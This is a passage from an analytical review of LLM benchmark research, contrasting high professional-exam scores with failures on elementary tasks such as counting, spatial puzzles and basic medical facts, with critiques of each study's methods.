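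Both self-grading scores were doubled, so the actual rates are 11% for incoherence and 31% for the lower bound. Claude 3.5's incoherence score of 1.04 in game theory means that the model disagreed with its own examples 52% of the time, slightly more often than if it had guessed.

The table gives all the results as plain error rates.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Disagrees with its own examples | Fails the self-grading test |
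|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6% | 41% |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8% | 33% |
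| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1% | 33% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% | 31% |

These error rates are still high for concepts the models had just defined. Mancoridis and colleagues also conclude that the failures reflect "deeper internal incoherence", but the table supports this for only some of the models. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o contradicted nearly a third of their own examples. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted only 2% of its own, yet misclassified 23.5% of the researchers' examples. It may have applied the concepts consistently, but differently from the researchers' labels, or the researchers' examples may have been harder than its own.

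The three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini, were more coherent on average than the other six, mostly because Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had very high incoherence scores. On the self-grading test, the reasoning models did about the same as the others, with average failure rates of about 30% and 31%. DeepSeek-R1 shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3 but has extra training in reasoning. R1 was somewhat better than V3 at classifying, about equal at generating and clearly worse at editing. Thinking for longer may help a model stay consistent without correcting a mistaken idea, but two models are too few to settle this.

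### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the test to people, so the claim that these failures aren't human rests on an assumption. Students often recite definitions they can't apply. Many people who can define iambic pentameter, for example, would struggle to write a Shakespearean sonnet in it. If people can define a concept without being able to use it, the definition isn't a keystone for that concept. In that case, a model that can define the concept but not use it has either misunderstood it or lacks the skill to apply it, but hasn't shown potemkin understanding as the paper defines it.

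The paper partly answers this objection by enlarging the keystone set. In a simulation, the researchers required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications before they credited a model with knowing a concept. They then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions about using the concept. Success rose from 0.19 when they required only the definition to 0.40 when they also required four classifications, which they call a modest gain.

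The gain is larger than it sounds if success means getting all ten questions right, as it appears to. A model that answered each question correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right about 39% of the time. The score of 0.40 could therefore reflect fairly good use of most concepts. Still, a few worked examples evidently reveal more than a definition does, though they don't rule out further mistakes.

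To show that the tasks weren't too hard for people, the appendix lists errors that someone who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make. Some examples are convincing, such as the model that correctly defined a slant rhyme, in which words sound similar but don't fully rhyme, and then offered "glow" and "leather". Others are less clear. One model had to add a line to a post to show the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice you. It wrote that the post's author felt watched while talking but knew that this probably wasn't true. The researchers count this as a failure because the post's author doesn't really believe it, but a psychology student could easily write the same line. Hand-picked examples also can't replace a measured human error rate.

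The labels for psychological biases are another weak point. In one Reddit post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend hides her phone and avoids talking about herself. Psychologists decided whether he was showing "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Three psychologists judged each question of this kind, and the majority view became the correct answer. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed.

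Models did worst at classifying these posts, with a plain error rate of about 35%, compared with 27% for literary techniques and 21% for game theory. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error rate in game theory, at 9%, but tied for the highest on biases, at 41%. This pattern makes more sense if many of the bias labels are debatable than if the test measured only understanding. Removing the biases would lower the classification error but not eliminate it.

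A model can understand a concept and still make a clear mistake when using it. To complete a haiku, a model has to count syllables, but it processes text as tokens, which often don't match syllables. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that models often state principles correctly but fail to carry them out, and that the problem lies in computation rather than access to knowledge. On this view, a model may understand what a haiku is but be bad at counting. The potemkin rate doesn't distinguish between these two problems, but asking the model to count the syllables in each line separately would help to tell them apart.

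### The generative AI paradox

An earlier project did measure people. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models acquire the ability to produce expert-like work more easily than the ability to understand it, whereas people usually need the understanding first. They put this in terms of two scores on a task t, g for generation and u for understanding:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

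If a person and a model are equally good at producing something, the person should be better at understanding it by more than a reasonably large margin ε.

In one set of experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers to a task and also tried to pick the correct answer from a list. Online workers judged the written answers and did the picking task themselves. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one model beat the human score for writing but fell below it for picking, and both models did so on seven. GPT-4 always picked the correct summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but its accuracy fell to 19% when they were subtly wrong, while people's accuracy stayed high.

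West and colleagues also questioned models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. The researchers tested how well people answered questions about the models' texts, but assumed that people could answer questions about their own writing.

The paradox involves a different gap from the potemkin test, where models could explain a concept but often failed to produce an example. In both cases, researchers showed that models may have one skill but lack another that people with the first usually have. West and colleagues suggest that this is partly because training rewards models for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only if it helps them do so.

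### Newer models

Both papers tested models that are now old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the potemkin test on 2026 models. The idea has still spread. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that define a rhyme scheme and then misapply it "in ways that no human who can give the definition would", although no human baseline supports that comparison.

Related tests suggest that the gap persists but varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a person knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model identified mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On a second, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did better on one kind of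 applied question than on identifying mental states.

Stronger models may have a smaller gap. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people's rights in difficult circumstances. A judge gave each response two scores from 1 to 5, one for understanding the situation and one for working out what the person could do. All 15 models scored lower on the second measure, by 24% on average, but the difference was only 5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and between 28% and 37% for the four weakest models. The benchmark doesn't test definitions, and the second task may be harder for people too.

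## Elementary tasks given to the strongest models

Most of the models in the paired tests and the potemkin test are now old. The best evidence about the models of late 2026 comes from simpler tests, which ask elementary questions repeatedly without pairing them with harder ones. These tests show how often strong models fail easy questions and whether they fail the same ones each time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

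Two scores describe repeated attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a model that is right 97% of the time, pass@4 is nearly 100%, because the chance of four failures in a row is less than one in a million. Its pass^4 is only 0.97 to the power 4, or 88.5%. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one good proof, so pass@k is the relevant score. Pass^k is the relevant score for a hospital that uses a model to convert every dose without checking the results, and for anyone who relies on a long chain of steps.

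Real attempts often aren't independent. A model that always gets the same 97 out of 100 questions right and the other three wrong also has 97% accuracy, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 97%. The wider the gap between the two scores, the more of the model's errors are occasional slips rather than repeated failures on the same questions.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure what they call the reliability floor, meaning how consistently a model gets elementary tasks right over repeated attempts and close variants. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with a "seed" question and three variants that change details but keep the task the same. In one family, every picture shows words in coloured letters. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, and the variants ask about the third letters, the vowels or the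 second consonants.

Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. If a model is right c times out of six, its pass^4 for that question is the share of all possible sets of four attempts that contain no mistake:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(6, 4) is 15. A model that answers a question correctly all six times scores 1 on it. With one mistake it scores 5/15, or 1/3, with two it scores 1/15, and with three or more it scores 0. The main measure, family pass^4, multiplies the scores of the four questions in a family. It estimates the chance that the model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each question four times. The measure is strict, since a single mistake in a family's 24 attempts cuts its score from 1 to 1/3.

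| Model | pass@4 | Single attempt | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.4% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.9% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.0% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.4% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

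The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires just one correct answer in the 16 attempts. Kelly and colleagues therefore conclude that when leading models fail elementary tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability.

That conclusion fits the best model poorly. If GPT-6.2 Astra made random slips on 2.2% of attempts, its pass@4 would be nearly 100% and its pass^4 about 91%. The actual scores are 97.9% and 97.5%, so nearly all its errors must come from about eleven questions that it got wrong almost every time. Family pass@4 doesn't reveal such errors, because a correct answer to any of the four questions counts as success. The model usually solved the other questions in those families, so it has the general skill, such as counting, but may lack a narrower one, such as counting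 objects that partly hide each other.

Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three questions together had only 11 failures. A hospital that asked several models the same question and trusted the majority answer would not catch shared errors like these.

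Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A few failures were refusals or similar non-answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of attempts, and its family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if these non-answers counted as correct.

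Most of the exam is basic only in that people find it easy. The mathematical and algorithmic questions, such as sorting a list or comparing quantities, come closer to testing skills that harder work logically requires. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 on these questions was 98.3%, its highest among the exam's four broad areas.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues started with elementary mistakes that people had shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each seed question had to be simple, solvable without expertise, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four attempts. Variants of the seed questions went through a similar filter with seven models.

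This filter is weaker than it sounds. Even if all five models were right 97% of the time, there would be a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer in the 20 attempts at a question. The panel also included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was right on only 65% of single attempts in the final exam. GPT-6.2 Astra can therefore score nearly 98% on an exam made up entirely of questions that at least one model got wrong.

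The exam still leaves out every question that the panel always got right, so it overstates how often models fail at elementary tasks in general. If the panel made errors on only one in ten candidate questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have answered all the others correctly, its error rate over all the candidates would be about 0.2% instead of 2.2%. Kelly and colleagues don't report how many candidates they rejected, so the size of the correction is unknown.

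Choosing questions that models fail also tends to select faulty questions, because every model fails a question whose answer key is wrong. After checking that people could solve the seeds, the researchers had 251 families left, and they dropped another 115 after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording and wrong answers. Some faulty questions may remain, and they would be hard to tell apart from valid questions that a good model always fails. An AI judge rated only 3% of all answers marked wrong as possibly right, but the share could be higher among the best model's few errors.

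The selection also makes progress look faster than it was, because GPT-5.5 was on the panel and the exam consists partly of its mistakes. Its family pass^4 was 51.7%. But GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't on the panel and scored only 54.2%, so most of the improvement to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% seems to be real.

The selection worked in the opposite direction for people. Four people tried each seed, and Kelly and colleagues dropped seeds that fewer than three of them solved, which raised human accuracy from 80.3% to about 91%. Even in the final exam, all four people were right on only 86 of the 136 seeds (63%). The closest measure for models is pass^4, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.5%. The comparison is rough, because one careful person might be much more consistent than four different people. But the exam gives no evidence that people would have a higher reliability floor than the best models. It mainly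 shows that models make different mistakes from people. For example, three of the four people made mistakes when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

### Counting, tracing and comparing

A model can do well on *Humanity's First Exam* and very badly on other pictures that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 17 tasks that require looking at a picture repeatedly. Some involve counting things scattered across the image, such as the closed loops in a tangle of rope. Others involve following a path or comparing small details in different places.

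In the July 2026 study, GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, solving 9 of the 85 items (10.6%). Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per item. Yet GPT-5.5 was right on 84.5% of single attempts in *Humanity's First Exam*, even though the questions were chosen partly on the basis of its own errors.

An image generator turned exact diagrams into realistic scenes for the test, and it could have changed the number of loops or broken a path in the process. The high human scores suggest that this seldom happened. To see whether models could guess the answers from the wording alone, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the pictures. It solved two, as many as it solved with the pictures but without reasoning.

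The wrong answers suggest that the models don't inspect the images thoroughly. They counted too few objects, and missed more as the true number increased. When they had to list points or regions along a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never completed a route. On two of the comparison tasks, they missed 73% to 100% of the real differences, depending on the model and its settings, but rarely reported differences that weren't there.

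These are failures to read the input. People find the tasks easier than expert work, but most expert work does not require the same skills. However, checking a wiring diagram requires tracing lines, and some work with medical images requires comparing small details.

No ActiveVision scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 seem to be public, and the older scores may be badly out of date. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, family pass^4 rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. But that exam's pictures are easier, so the improvement may not carry over to tangled ropes.

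### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, because the car must be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes putting the question to 53 models, which had to choose one option and give a reason. According to a summary by felix089, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, 11 models were right when asked once, but only five were right in all ten runs. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten.

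In another survey, Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. When Opper asked the newer Claude Opus 4.8, it chose driving and gave the correct reason, but that was only one run. A famous question is also a poor test of newer models, which may have seen the answer in training.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a broader test of 100 questions in 20 categories, each with a different trap. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had the highest accuracy of the eight models, 80.3%, and answered 74.0% of the questions correctly on every run. The text describes ten runs per question, but the tables list 300 answers per model, which is three runs per question. Questions like the rental car one were among the hardest, with an average accuracy of 40%.

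Tang designed the questions to be "trivially easy for humans" but didn't test any people. At least one answer is debatable. In that question, a boat needs repair and the dock is 100 metres along the shore. The expected answer is that the owner should sail there, but sailing a damaged boat may be unwise. Three of the questions never received a correct answer from any model. Without human scores, it is hard to tell whether those three expose a shared weakness or have bad answer keys.

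A correct answer to this kind of question can also be misleading. A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test without considering where the car needs to be. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change reverses the right answer. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. The researchers measured what they call selectivity:

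selectivity = P(cautious choice when needed) − P(cautious choice when not needed)

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, and a model that always makes the cautious choice has a selectivity of 0. Claude Opus 4.6 made that choice almost every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, so it scored 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The people who helped validate the questions scored 0.87, which is somewhat inflated because their agreement determined which questions were kept. At least one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched them with a score of 0.88.

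Washing a car requires the car to be present, and models surely have this knowledge. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to confirm that models fail to use such knowledge rather than lack it. They gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres underwater, with numbers that invited a calculation. Requests were included only if they made a strong model fail, so the scores don't show how common such errors are. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining to give a plan 54.8% of the time. In another 13.5% of cases, it identified the problem but gave a plan anyway, which is less harmful than missing the problem.

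When Wu and colleagues removed the misleading framing, models often produced the relevant fact. But the researchers describe this check for cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about answers that never mention the problem.

Changing only the surrounding instructions can also make a strong model fail an elementary question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt that guided its reasoning. With the same guidance inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The model clearly had the knowledge it needed. A company that tests such a model with a short prompt and then deploys it with a long one could easily miss the failure.

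### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

A puzzle about a family is the clearest case of a model having the parts of an answer but not combining them. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models four versions of the puzzle that differed only in the numbers. GPT-4 got one version right nearly every time and another almost never. It averaged 48%, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and close to zero for many other models.

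To find out what was going wrong, the researchers asked three easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls are in the family (M + 1). The last question takes the same addition as the original puzzle and also requires counting Alice as a girl. Models that failed the original generally did well on all three, and changing the numbers made little difference.

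The models could therefore read the numbers, follow the family relationships and add, but they often failed to consider the family from the brother's point of view. They passed the logical prerequisites and failed the slightly harder question, which is the reverse of a basic-knowledge failure. The puzzle is still basic in the sense that people find it easy. On versions with low accuracy, the most common answer was usually wrong, so a majority vote over repeated attempts would not have helped.

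Reasoning models did better but could still be erratic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% on a 2024 mathematics competition and 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends instead of siblings. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 73% on the competition and only 0.3% on the puzzle. Most people would expect anyone who can solve competition problems to solve this puzzle too, although one ability doesn't logically imply the other. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did much better, averaging above 70% with little variation between versions.

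Those results may be partly due to the puzzle's fame. It became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved the original but did poorly on a very similar version that hadn't been published. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced the pattern by training a small Llama model on examples of the original puzzle. The model solved that puzzle but still failed the similar one. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to avoid this problem.

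The family study includes no models from 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, though, people did worst on logical deduction, and the 18 models almost always answered those questions correctly. Short puzzles in plain text are probably no longer a major weakness of the strongest models, at least when they can reason before answering.

### What more thinking repairs

Most current models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Kelly and colleagues ran all 18 models at low effort and at the highest setting they tested. The table gives family pass^4 at low effort, then at high effort.

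| Model | Mathematical and algorithmic questions | Vision questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% → 96.0% | 84.3% → 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |

Thinking helps most when the model has to carry out a procedure in text. Across the 18 models, higher effort raised family pass^4 by an average of 26 points on tasks such as reversing or editing a string of letters, but by only 2 points on counting objects in pictures. The model has the whole string as text, so it can work through it letter by letter and correct mistakes. If it has misread a picture, longer reasoning may build on the same mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, gaining 20 points on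 vision questions.

The amount of thinking needed can be small. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 204 tokens per question at its highest setting and 14 at low effort. Gemini 4 Neon used more than twelve times as many tokens at its highest setting as at low effort, with no overall gain. When a user chooses a fast, cheap setting, the same model may therefore be much less reliable on elementary tasks, especially the arithmetic and text handling that other work depends on.

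Models sometimes reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step but then wrote down something else. Most of the 132 cases came from the smallest models.

Extra thinking helped much less on the other tests. On BrainBench, it added about 3 percentage points for each of the two models that Tang tested with and without it. GPT-5.4 scored 27 points lower on physics questions with extra thinking, which Tang attributes to overthinking. But each category has only five questions, and the drop amounts to four answers out of 15. On ActiveVision, going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 2 to 9 items out of 85 and cost nearly a hundred times as much.

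Letting models write programs to analyse the pictures helped more. Claude Fable 5 then solved 43 of the ActiveVision items instead of three, although it took about 14 minutes and $7.63 per item. The programs compared shapes well but often failed on realistic textures. In one maze, a program labelled a shadowed hedge as part of a path, and the model accepted the false route even though the program's drawing showed the mistake.

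## Professional exam scores set against basic tests in the same field

Questions about tangled ropes and trips to the car wash have little to do with most professional work, but in a few professions researchers have tested models on both expert-level questions and simpler knowledge or skills from the same field. Most of this evidence comes from medicine.

### Japan's medical licensing exam

Medical graduates in Japan have to pass a national exam of 400 questions before they can practise. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave the 2019 and 2025 exams to four leading models in August 2025, with web search switched off. They excluded seven unusable questions, leaving 793. All four models passed both exams comfortably. In the larger part of the 2025 exam, where the pass mark was 221 out of 300, students averaged about 230 and the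 models scored about 290.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the exam scores. The health ministry published the 2025 questions and answers after the models' training data ended, and the models did about as well on that exam as on the older one.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Moderate | Difficult | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 96.1% |
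| GPT-5 | 96.3% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 97.3% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96.1% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 92.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.6% | 98.2% | 93.7% | 90.2% | 97.1% | 91.1% |

A question counted as easy if at least 90% of medical students had answered it correctly, and as difficult if fewer than 70% had. All four models did better on the easy questions than on the difficult ones. *Humanity's First Exam* showed the opposite pattern, but Kelly and colleagues chose its questions because models get them wrong. On an ordinary exam, models usually do well on the questions that students find easy.

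The models still missed some easy questions. Of their 117 combined mistakes, 34 (29%) were on questions that at least nine in ten students had got right. Each model answered each question only once, so the results can't distinguish one-off slips from lasting gaps in knowledge.

A doctor and a medical student reviewed the mistakes and sorted 78 of them into three groups. In 32 cases the model had misread an image, and in 15 it had put the wrong action first. In the other 31 it had picked the one correct option along with wrong ones. Each section of the exam starts with an instruction to choose one option by default. But Liu and colleagues entered most questions in a fresh chat with no added prompt, and they don't say whether they copied this instruction. If they didn't, a quarter of all the mistakes may not reflect gaps in medical knowledge.

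The researchers also conclude that the models' basic knowledge is nearly perfect, at about 99%, and that their mistakes are concentrated in clinical questions. This conclusion seems to result from an error in the totals. The two exams had 300 general questions, which mostly test recall, but the combined scores were calculated out of 293. With the correct totals, the models scored 95.3% to 96.7% on general questions and 94.9% to 97.8% on clinical ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the clinical questions.

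Results from other exams don't appear to show expertise without basic knowledge. On the French questions in *MediQAl*, models scored about 5 percentage points lower when a question required reasoning than when it tested understanding or recall. For reasoning models, the gap on multiple-choice questions was only about 2 points. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.84% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and that its biggest gains over GPT-4o were on a harder test.

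### Single facts and rare terms

Exam questions usually combine several facts with some reasoning. To test the facts alone, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, wrote true-or-false statements from the Unified Medical Language System, a database with millions of medical terms and the relations between them. Each statement is "one-hop", meaning that it uses a single relation, such as which drug is unsafe for which disease. For every true statement, the researchers made three false ones by swapping in another term of the same type. Overall accuracy is therefore:

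accuracy = ¼ × accuracy on true statements + ¾ × accuracy on false statements

The GPT models averaged 83%, the Claude 3 models 77% and the Llama 3 models 68%. These results are less impressive than they look, because a model that answered "false" every time would score 75%. GPT-4o rejected about 92% of the false statements but accepted only 64% of the true ones.

Accuracy also varied by type of term, from 95% for proteins and 93% for drugs to 55% for hormones and 41% for signs and symptoms. Guessing would give 50%, so ignorance alone can't explain the 41%. The models must have tended to choose the wrong answer, perhaps because of how the statements were phrased.

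Li and colleagues trace the weak results mainly to rare terms, which they identified partly by counting how often terms appear in medical papers. Their examples include asterixis, swallow syncope (fainting when swallowing) and prednisolone hexanoate. Some rare terms are still basic knowledge for a doctor. Asterixis, for example, is a flapping tremor of the hands that medical students learn to look for in patients with liver failure, and recognising it can be necessary for a diagnosis. Prednisolone hexanoate is trivia, since it is an obscure form of a common steroid and most doctors could work for a lifetime without hearing of it.

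Some of the statements might puzzle doctors too. The answer key marks it as true that the gastrointestinal tract is the primary site of a bile duct tumour, but a doctor could reasonably object that the primary site is the bile duct. Other mistakes are harder to excuse, such as GPT-4o-mini agreeing that a multivitamin tablet contained Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

GPT-4o took both kinds of test. It scored 89.2% on the Japanese exam in an earlier study by the same team, but rejected more than a third of the true one-hop statements. These results show only that a model can score high on the exam with patchy knowledge of single facts. They don't establish a basic-knowledge failure, because nobody checked whether the exam questions depended on those statements.

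When GPT-4o could consult relevant entries from the database, its accuracy rose from about 85% to 96.5%, and it accepted 99% of the true statements. The entries came from the same collection as the questions, so this was close to an open-book exam with the answers in the book. A hospital's reference works would not always match a doctor's question so closely.

### Altered exam questions

A model can also pass an exam by recognising familiar questions or typical right answers. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models then answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions.

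| Model | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should do equally well on both forms, because the medicine hasn't changed. But the task is slightly different, since the original question asks for the best option, while the altered one requires confidence that every remaining option is wrong. If the question is what to do next for a patient, the second-best action may still look acceptable. People would probably lose marks too, though the researchers didn't test this. Still, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost far less than the rest,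 so much of the drop was avoidable.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested eight models on questions from four medical benchmarks that they had altered in several ways. They used only questions that the models under comparison had already answered correctly. Shuffling the options made little difference to the large models, but the small ones often changed their answers. The small models were much more consistent when the researchers turned the questions into true-or-false statements. The researchers conclude that the small models mostly had the knowledge but had been repeating memorised answers.

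That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours it. Guessing is right half the time on true-or-false statements and at most a quarter of the time with four or five options, so some of the improvement would appear even if the small models knew nothing. The clearest weakness the study found also affected large models. All eight models often failed when "None of the above" replaced the correct option. When the prompt told them to give that answer if nothing else fitted, but the list didn't include it, most stayed correct less than 40% of the time.

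Both studies keep ordinary patients and change the answer options. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, instead wrote 100 questions in which the usual answer is wrong. Psychologists use the term "Einstellung effect" for the tendency to stick with a familiar method when it no longer fits. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain. GPT-4o answered that a brain bleed was possible, even though the question said the patient had no brain.

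The questions require only what doctors learn early in their clinical training. GPT-4o overlooked that the first step with an apparently unconscious patient is to try to wake them. OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring a patient's blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the models, with 52%, while five doctors averaged 66%.

These are trick questions, and most of the doctors got 20 of them wrong. On those 20, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, about the same as on the full set. In some cases, it followed the unusual details more carefully than the doctors did. The test shows that models can fail to apply elementary medical knowledge when a familiar pattern points elsewhere, but it can't show how often that happens with real patients, whose cases rarely include details as unusual as a missing brain.

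All the models in these three studies date from early 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, a team with several of the same researchers, still described models as strong on specialist board exams but weaker at complex medical reasoning (*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Their new benchmark can be regenerated, so memorised answers should be less useful.

### Strong recall and weak case work

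Models tested on a general-practice benchmark from China recalled facts well but struggled with cases. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had ten models answer 3,661 multiple-choice questions, write diagnoses and treatment plans for 70 real outpatients, and interview simulated patients based on the same cases. Six general practitioners took parts of the test for comparison.

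The models generally beat the doctors on the multiple-choice questions. On the written cases, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, was about as good as doctors with less than five years' experience, and the others were worse. None of the nine models that interviewed patients scored above 56 out of 100 for taking a history. In one case of abdominal pain, o1-preview didn't ask how bad the pain was or whether it spread, although the answers help distinguish appendicitis from gallbladder disease.

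The models seemed to have the facts and fall short on the harder work, but some of their mistakes in that work were elementary. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B classed a patient with stage 5 kidney disease as stage 3, although the stages mostly follow from fixed ranges of a standard kidney measurement. In another case, Qwen2.5-72B recommended 10,000 units of a drug where the guidelines call for 100,000. It also invented grades for diseases, such as "acute appendicitis Grade 0", in 42 of the 43 cases the researchers checked for this.

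A multiple-choice question about the stages of kidney disease, like other tests of isolated facts, might not have revealed the first mistake. However, the benchmark is small, with only two doctors at each level of experience, and the models it tested are now old.

### Left, right and the number of kidneys

Reading a scan requires knowing which side is which, because nobody can report which lung has a tumour without telling left from right. By convention, the patient's right appears on the left of the image, as if the doctor were facing the patient. Liu and colleagues found the four models that took the Japanese exam got this wrong on X-rays and CT scans.

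An experiment with older models shows how such errors can arise. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and three other models whether one organ was above, below, left or right of another in 4,878 slices from abdominal CT scans. They randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that the models couldn't rely on textbook anatomy to answer. All four models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

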